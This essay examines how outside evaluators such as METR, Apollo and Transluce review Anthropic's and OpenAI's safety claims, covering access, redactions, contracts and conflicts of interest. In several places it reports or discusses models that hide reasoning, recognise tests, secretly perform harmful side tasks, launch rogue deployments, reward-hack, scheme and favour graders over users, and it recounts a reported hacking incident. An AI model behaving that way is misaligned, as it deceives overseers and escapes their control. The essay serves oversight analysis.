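The closest thing in AI to a second opinion is a series of reviews by METR, the nonprofit that grew out of the team that tested GPT-4. Anthropic writes a risk report arguing that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR judges the argument. METR accepts no compensation for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but developers have given it access to models and free usage. Anthropic still chose the reviewer and decided what to share.

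| Review published | Subject | Time from first draft or documents to publication | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About ten weeks | Agrees that the risk is low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | About four weeks | Agrees that the risk is very low but not negligible |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 automating research | About nine weeks | Agrees that the risk is very low, but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate |

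All three reviews appeared after Anthropic had released the models, so they could not have delayed a release. METR wrote in March that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft review by its internal critics. It also provided sample data from its alignment tests, which look for harmful tendencies in a model, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling on how dangerous the model was. METR could ask Anthropic staff questions in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also let METR discuss the early Opus 4 snapshot with Apollo.

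METR still had to trust Anthropic on much of this. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers. METR tried to check the answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

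Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out. Anthropic first told METR that there had been only negligible training pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, but a reviewer who accepted it would have passed it on.

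Anthropic also argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that some bad behaviour might need no written reasoning. For instance, the model might learn to recognise a test and behave well in it without writing that it had noticed. If so, good results on Anthropic's tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic thought. METR considered this unlikely to create a serious risk in such a limited model.

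### How METR judged the redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages Anthropic had cut from the October report. METR considered what had been cut, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the cuts small, clearly marked and justified. It also persuaded Anthropic to describe in general terms the missing evidence about how Opus 4 differed from other models, because METR's conclusions partly depended on that evidence.

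This is sensible because readers cannot judge the reasons for a cut without seeing the passage, but a reviewer who has read it can judge for them, as long as they trust the reviewer.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was somewhat more critical of the five passages cut from the report on Opus 4.6. METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. It also found that one of the four passages withheld as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

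METR judged only what Anthropic had cut from the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR did not assess whether those answers should have been public. METR dropped two objections and softened a third because of information in these answers that readers never saw. In another private answer, Anthropic said that a test of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out harmful side tasks had problems with its method, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

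### Drafts, vetoes and a survey of sixteen people

METR gives Anthropic a draft of each review, and Anthropic then revises its own report. In October 2025, an earlier draft listed 23 issues and the final review listed 12, some of them new. The decrease may mean that Anthropic fixed real faults, but an outsider who sees only the final version cannot tell a fault that the developer fixed from one that the reviewer dropped.

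METR improved on this in 2026 by publishing its March review in two versions, one for Anthropic's original report and one for the revised report, with an appendix listing every issue it had removed (METR, 2026). Opinion letters on tax shelters came with no such record. Anyone commissioning outside reviews could copy METR's practice at almost no cost.

Anthropic had more formal power over publication in 2026 than METR had described the year before. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic checked all the reviews for confidential information. METR wrote that it changed no conclusions in the October review as a result. For both 2026 reviews, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR said this was because the two organizations were still piloting the process, and that it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions. Anthropic had agreed that METR could tell the public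 a review was under way, so the public could have noticed a veto.

Anthropic did not use the veto, even on an unflattering review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the claim that Opus 4.6 could not automate scientific research to a dangerous extent. The model was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests to show what it could not do, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

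Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. Five had originally answered differently. Three of them thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and decided that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It disclosed both the original answers and the follow-up in the model's system card. METR worried that people might give more reassuring answers in a conversation with the company than in a survey. It saw no reason to think there had been strong pressure, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

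One of the five had never directly answered the question again. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) treated Anthropic's "none" as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

The survey's wording was arguably a bigger problem. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have given that answer. They could also see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold.

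METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. A reader told only that METR agreed would therefore misjudge the strength of Anthropic's case. A customer or legislator relying on an outside review should ask whether the reviewer found the developer's evidence sufficient, as well as whether it agreed with the developer about the risk.

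The decision to seek a review has mostly remained with the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the bodies that oversee its safety decisions, can request an outside review of a risk report. Zvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not request one for the August 2026 report and should do so next time. Such a request would resemble auditing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, where directors from outside management hire the auditor.

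### One report on four companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI systems inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of AI agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the systems could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

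The companies could decide which of their private information METR disclosed, but they had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. Because METR assessed several companies in one public report, each company also had less control over how it was portrayed.

METR was unusually frank about the weaknesses of this arrangement. Until a participant approved the use of its private information, it could have left without the public finding out. Readers therefore know which four companies stayed but, as with opinion shopping, can't tell whether a fifth left because it disliked what METR was finding.

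METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither fully defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions. The companies were not paying METR, so the admission is good evidence that dependence on access can influence even an unpaid assessor.

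### How much assessors get to see

Document reviewers have had weeks or months for their work, while testers of unreleased models often get days. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also reports that the time given to outsiders ranged from none before release to more than 20 working days.

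The kind of access also varies. With "black-box" access, a tester can only send the model requests and read its replies, sometimes along with its reasoning. "Grey-box" access also shows the tester some of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. "White-box" access covers the whole system and lets the tester train the model further. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers often get only black-box access and limited information that they often cannot verify.

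Limited access can lead testers to overstate or understate a model's dangers, but it is especially likely to produce false reassurance. A tester who gets a model to do something dangerous has direct evidence that it can, while one who fails may not have tried hard enough. If a model behaves dangerously once in every 1,000 attempts on average, a tester with time for 500 attempts will see nothing wrong about 61% of the time. With 3,000 attempts, this falls to 5%. That rate of dangerous behavior matters for a product that handles millions of requests a day.

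Repeated attempts will not reveal an ability that something hides every time. A released model's safeguards may block a request that the model could easily answer, and a criminal might later find a way around them. To rule out a hidden ability, a tester needs a version without the safeguards, and ideally permission to train the model on the task. Results also depend on how much effort goes into the test. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. In its October review, METR thought the model might manage hour-long software tasks reliably if someone spent heavily on it, for instance by running it 1,000 times and taking the most common answer.

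Internal records can expose mistakes that tests miss. METR could not have learned from black-box testing that one of the 16 employees never answered the survey question. Records also help testers judge the quality of the company's own tests, and so decide what to focus on in a short testing period.

Few assessors can overcome these limits without a developer's help. METR's list of model evaluations from 2023 to September 2026 has 15 entries, 12 of them marked as partnerships with the developers. The other three cover publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR says it also occasionally tests other models independently, but only after release.

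### The security objection

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that a tester who knows a model's safety filters in detail also knows how to get past them, and could leak that knowledge to criminals. Even word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. A dishonest tester could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. A tester who works with several developers may also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another, a particular concern because so few organisations do this work.

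Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries. A developer can let testers use internal tools through a controlled connection, without handing over the model. It can give them accounts that expire, record everything they open, or make them read sensitive papers in a guarded room. Some technical methods for testing a model without exposing its secrets still need too much computing power or are awkward to use.

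Assessors can also take their own precautions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unannounced model, and they refer to it by a codename.

The argument from other industries is plausible but not conclusive, because a stolen model may be worth more than most of the secrets that auditors handle. Better evidence comes from early 2026, when four competitors gave METR the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models. Security concerns therefore do not rule out deep access for a trusted assessor, although they may still be a good reason to limit how many assessors get it.

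The objection also has little bearing on how long a test should last. A developer that trusts an assessor with a model for five days would take little more security risk by allowing fifteen. The main drawbacks of a longer test are the staff time it takes and a possible delay to the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one employee to deal with the assessor and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

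### AEF-1 and the four assurance levels

In 2025, Conrad Stosz and colleagues published AEF-1, one attempt at standard terms, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its rule on access, which calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated".

This rule gives an assessor something to cite in a negotiation, but how much access it requires depends on the scope of the assessment. Black-box access is enough to test whether a chatbot refuses a list of dangerous questions, but usually not whether the model could answer them. A developer could therefore follow the rule and still give little access by asking a narrow question. The EU's Code of Practice leaves similar room by calling for "appropriate" access. To fill this gap, Charnock and colleagues suggest limited access for a minor update,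 and white-box access with comprehensive information when a release decision depends on the result.

The other attempt is the January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing, whose lead author, Miles Brundage, founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote such audits. The proposal defines four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor gets more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company more broadly. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further but are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

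Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of practice in January 2026. The assessments in this period fit on the scale roughly as follows.

| Assessment | Approximate level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3 | None | The developer ran the test itself |
| Apollo's test of Claude Opus 4 | AAL-1 at most | It covered one early version and one type of risk |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 | METR saw internal documents but could not verify some important facts |
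| METR's report on four companies | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | It covered how whole companies used AI, but relied on information they supplied |

The scale would help readers only if assessors used it honestly, and an assessor who wants more work has a reason to claim a higher level. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a body modelled on the PCAOB to audit the auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation. They would also require standard terms of engagement to prevent opinion shopping, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

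They also propose that an audit's findings should lapse when the facts behind them change. This would have helped with Claude Opus 4, because Apollo's results concerned a version that Anthropic later changed. METR's reviews show how such a rule might work. Anthropic listed the assumptions under which its conclusion would also hold for later models. METR wanted to add another, that no other major AI developer was using Claude at large scale with weaker safeguards. If that stopped being true, Anthropic would have to reconsider the conclusion.

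Several people who helped write the proposal work for organisations that could carry out the audits or profit from them, including METR, Apollo and the AI Underwriting Company. It would be hard to write good rules without their expertise, but they have an interest in making audits common, and perhaps in setting requirements that their own organisations can meet. The paper gives their affiliations.

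### What the certificates cover

Many business customers rely on more routine documents, and often ask a software seller for a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate before buying. AI developers obtain these too. The seller normally pays for the assessment and has a large say in its scope.

| Document | What the assessor examines | What the client chooses |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Controls over data security, and optionally over availability, accuracy of processing, confidentiality and privacy | The system and the optional subjects |
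| ISO 42001 certificate | The way an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments | The parts of the organisation and the AI activities to include |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Safeguards and behaviour of an AI agent, such as its security and reliability | The product to submit |

Accounting firms write SOC 2 reports under the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Type 2 reports are generally more useful to customers because staff can ignore well-designed controls, as happened with Sidley Austin's rules for tax opinions.

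An ISO 42001 certificate covers a developer's management practices. It can show that the developer has a procedure for assessing the risks of a new model and that people follow it. The model may still be unsafe, because a company can follow a procedure carefully and reach the wrong conclusion.

AIUC-1 assesses the product more directly, because it involves testing how an AI agent behaves. It comes from the AI Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for AI agents. Insurance could improve the incentives, since an insurer that has to pay for failures loses money if its certificates are too generous. This works only for harms that lead to claims. A customer who loses money because an agent issued false refunds will probably file a claim, but people may never trace a subtler harm to the agent.

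The main danger with all these documents is that readers will think they cover more than they do. An accountant could have written an accurate and favourable SOC 2 report on Anthropic's data security in the same week that Apollo was advising against the early Opus 4. The two assessors would not have disagreed, because a SOC 2 report does not address whether a model deceives people.

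## Evaluators working inside AI labs, September to December 2026

A certificate, or a test just before release, cannot show what a model did while it was still inside the company. This problem became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

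Apollo also had more general reasons. A model can do harm during internal use, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which no test of the model alone can measure. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo was preparing to work inside developers, so it had a stake in this conclusion. The argument is still sound, because an outsider who receives only the final version cannot examine the earlier ones.

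### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a September essay on slowing AI development that every leading developer give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". He said Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. The outsiders would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

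The comparison with bank supervision makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority held by METR, the assessor Amodei named as an example.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Less than a week later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and they asked for at least five things:

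- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and accept no reward that depends on their findings. Developers do not own or govern them, or do other significant business with them.
- **Variety.** Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- **Openness.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak to the developer's board directly. The developer may redact material only in a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
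- **Protection from retaliation.** Developers do not sue evaluators over unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on their funding even after reporting them.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from customers' sensitive data, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

People from METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed in a personal capacity, and all three organizations later became evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI. The signatories were partly describing the terms they would like to work under, but they also know from experience which restrictions do the most damage. The list is a useful standard for comparison because some of them soon accepted less than it describes.

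In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, developers jointly promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". This wording allows a company to choose an evaluation, which, unlike an audit, does not have to end in a conclusion. The wording also leaves open who counts as independent and what happens when an assessor has a conflict of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far answered those questions in contracts with assessors they chose themselves.

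### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It said the evaluators would see that material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

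Anthropic also said it expects an evaluator to have expertise in testing leading models and to be independent, which rules out holding equity in the developer or depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets the equity and financial conditions fairly easily. Operational dependence is harder to rule out, because METR cannot do this work unless developers give it access.

The most important change was that METR got the narrower publication terms it had asked for in the spring. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, though Anthropic may still redact non-public information.

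METR published one last review under the old terms five days after the announcement. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

On 5 November METR published its first work under the new terms, an examination of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Although Anthropic now had less power over publication, it used that power much more than before. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

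The difference probably comes from what the reviewers had seen. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". The team inside the company saw extensive other data, including material a competitor would want. There is more to redact when an assessor learns more, so better access does not automatically give the public better evidence.

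Anthropic's reason for the cuts seems good. If AI development is already moving dangerously fast, it would be perverse to publish advice on how to speed it up. But the details that would help a rival are largely the same ones an outsider would need to check METR's conclusion, so more careful drafting cannot solve the problem. A second assessor or a government body could read the full version and say publicly whether it agreed, without revealing more secrets.

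METR's right to describe the redactions reduced the problem. METR told readers that Anthropic had redacted important evidence and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It also told them that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain, which a confident summary alone would not have shown.

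### A factor of 1.97

The November work also shows that reviewers can contribute by comparing a company's private and public statements. Anthropic's public risk report of August said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version was less confident, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

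METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. That is 1.5% below two, a difference too small to mean much for an estimate this uncertain. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was consistent with these figures, but a reader would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was safely below the threshold, while the company privately thought it might be above it. No test of a released model could have exposed this discrepancy.

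METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The second finding is unwelcome for a company that presents itself as careful, and Anthropic could not block it.

Embedding was only partly responsible, since METR had also read unredacted reports for its earlier reviews. The new arrangement removed the veto and gave METR much more internal data to compare with those reports. METR still could not show the public most of the evidence that had persuaded it.

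Anthropic also named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. It said it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face would be an unusual choice because models made by Anthropic's main rival had just harmed it, though that experience might make it a demanding assessor.

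### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a different job.

Apollo Research's evaluation at OpenAI is the broadest. A team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them or their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). By comparison, Apollo had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

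Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give models a reason to subvert control, that models do not do so in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. The assessment resembles an attestation, but the claims are important, and a single clear counterexample could refute some of them.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. It will have access to versions of the model saved during the run, records of what they did and OpenAI's monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within the run and the agreed access, so it can follow up on unexpected findings. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

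Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge whether OpenAI's own tests reliably detect problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). Its staff will have six weeks from early December. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's safety cases (documents arguing that a system is safe).

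Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Under the IAASB's definitions, work mainly for the client's benefit is consulting. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as a fourth independent check.

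None of this amounts to the access Altman pledged. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees.

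Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied to critics that the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question. The company told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The Forum had published a list of minimum conditions two months earlier, which OpenAI could have used.

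Ahmad's defence has some force on the narrow question of a test's quality, which Transluce can judge without reading everyone's messages. But the messages could show that staff had dropped a test because a model kept failing it, which Transluce might never otherwise think to ask about.

### The contracts compared

Three of the arrangements are known in enough detail to set side by side.

| Point of influence | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
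|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve its individual staff |
| Payment | METR takes no payment but receives free use of models | Apollo's general policy is to ask for a market-rate fee that does not depend on the result | None, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace |
| Scope | In the first assessment, how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Four claims about whether models subvert control | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
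| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and pre-approved employees | A handful of models and selected tests for six weeks, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
| Facts taken on trust | Some of Anthropic's internal figures | Some of OpenAI's records, and its formal statements about what employees said | Whether the tests and transcripts OpenAI selects are typical |
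| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

All three assessors may tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined. OpenAI's protocol also provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which the Pymetrics contract lacked.

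Anthropic has a right to redact, while OpenAI has a right to request redactions, which is weaker only if the assessor can refuse. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report but expects that OpenAI's restrictions could limit the evidence it shares. Both companies can ask for more redactions than the Forum would allow, because much non-public information has nothing to do with a critical interest.

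Apollo's contract has the clearest safeguard, which bars OpenAI from asking for text to be cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. This will be hard to enforce because nearly all the evidence for an unfavourable finding about an unreleased model is confidential, which will usually give OpenAI a permitted reason to ask. The safeguard should still protect the conclusion itself, even if readers lose the evidence for it.

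### From a remark to a published finding

A hypothetical case shows how the terms work together. Suppose an OpenAI engineer knows that a monitoring system failed for two days during a training run and wants to tell one of Apollo's assessors.

OpenAI keeps a list of employees it has approved to talk to Apollo. If an employee who is not on the list approaches an assessor, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive, so the employee can't raise a concern in confidence. Apollo can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but it has to know whom to ask for.

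If the engineer is on the list and describes the failure, Apollo still needs either a formal attestation from OpenAI that the statement is true or independent proof before it can publish the description. Apollo has some access to monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, so it might find a two-day gap in the records.

If Apollo finds nothing conclusive and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would learn that Apollo had heard something relevant, but perhaps not what it was. If Apollo finds the gap, OpenAI can ask it to redact the records as confidential, and Apollo can explain what difference the redaction makes.

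Attestation is sensible because employees can be mistaken, and accountants also ask managers to confirm facts in writing. But the rule gives the company some influence over evidence that may count against it. Apollo has a right to explain such limits, but readers would be less likely to overlook them if Apollo, like an accountant, could not give a clean conclusion without the necessary evidence.

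If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests catch deception in released models but miss it in an internal-only model, it could publish only the first finding. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, would receive the complete report. But the public would get a misleadingly favourable picture unless Transluce used its right to say that the restriction had affected its conclusions. This is a serious weakness in a programme whose main justification is that risks arise before release.

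### Who settles a dispute

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first takes the matter to its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

This is better than leaving the decision to the managers whose work is under review. It resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's use of audit committees, and the assessor's direct access to the committee meets one of the Forum's conditions. But apart from its right to explain the effect of restrictions, Transluce has no recourse outside OpenAI's structure.

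The committee's independence also depends on who its members are. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the 11 members of the Foundation's board also sit on the board of the for-profit company. Those nine have duties both to the charitable mission and to a business with investors to please. A small committee could be more independent than the whole board if it gave the other two members enough weight.

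### Why ties matter more when evidence is secret

Readers can use an assessor's published evidence to partly check whether friendship or money has affected its conclusion. If a company redacts that evidence, they have to rely on the assessor's judgement, so even a small doubt about that judgement can matter a lot.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. An assessor reports low risk for 95% of safe models and, by mistake, for 10% of dangerous ones. After a report of low risk, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 2.6%. If ties to the developer lead the assessor to report low risk for 40% of dangerous models instead, the chance falls only to about 9.5%. A reader who cannot see the evidence should therefore care about the assessor's donors and friends.

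#### METR

METR charges no fees for its risk assessments, so it faces a smaller self-interest threat than a commercial auditor does. But developers give METR free model access, which it also uses for research and engineering, so a developer that withdrew access would hurt that work too.

METR is funded by donations. Its supporters have included the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists. A donor has no direct reason to want a developer to pass an assessment unless the donor owns part of that developer, so anyone checking METR's independence should look at its large donors' investments.

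METR's social ties are better documented because it disclosed them itself. It says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for accountants, who generally have a conflict if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

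This is a fair criticism, since IESBA counts close relationships as a familiarity threat. It does not show that METR's findings are wrong, and the November findings did not obviously favour the company. A practical remedy would be to keep staff with close personal ties to a company from assessing it, as the financial rules do for people with shares, but the field is so small that this could leave few experienced people to do the work.

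OpenAI also has a tie to METR through Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September and had earlier founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. This tie could affect how outsiders see METR's work at OpenAI, though a director who knows METR well might also take its warnings more seriously.

#### Accenture

In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership to sell AI services to large companies, with a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in evaluations that lead businesses to trust Claude.

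This appears to conflict with the Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer. It also closely resembles Arthur Andersen's position at Enron. One partnership is a small part of Accenture's total revenue, but independence depends on how much the people doing the work rely on the client, as it did at Andersen.

Accenture could reduce the threat by separating its evaluators from the staff who sell Claude and by not tying their pay to the partnership. Even then, a reasonable outsider would probably doubt its independence. Accenture can still do useful work on Anthropic's controls, but its conclusions should count for less than those of an assessor without such a stake.

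#### Goodfire

Goodfire announced in April 2025 that Anthropic had invested in its $50 million funding round. If Anthropic still has that stake, a rival of OpenAI partly owns one of the organisations working inside OpenAI. That might make Goodfire too harsh in assessing OpenAI, or make OpenAI reluctant to share much with it.

According to Mowshowitz, the news site The Information also reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. If this is true, Goodfire turned down a great deal of money to remain independent. But it may attract another such offer, and its shareholders have a reason to want OpenAI to stay interested. The bid is only reported, so it deserves less weight than the investment.

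#### Apollo and Transluce

Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several research projects. One tested training methods OpenAI had designed to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. If OpenAI used those methods on the models now under assessment, Apollo could be judging something it helped improve, which would be a mild form of self-review.

The joint research has also produced unflattering results. In one project, Apollo and OpenAI found that models could increasingly favour their graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. This is some evidence that Apollo can work closely with OpenAI without going easy on it.

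Apollo Research differs from METR and Transluce over money. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and says it generally asks for a market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes staff from work on any company in which they have a financial interest. These rules cover the most obvious conflicts, but the hope of another contract could still influence Apollo's work.

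An evaluator can hope for further work even when it is unpaid. Transluce plans to follow its unpaid pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but has not settled the details with OpenAI. A harsh report on the pilot in January could make that negotiation harder. Transluce could protect itself by settling the terms before it publishes the report.

### Employees and the OpenAI dismissals

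Employees know things that nobody has written down, and Von Arx told NPR that they help outside researchers find their blind spots. Employees who talk without permission risk their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three people in autumn 2026 for allegedly sharing information with METR, and the three dispute the allegation.

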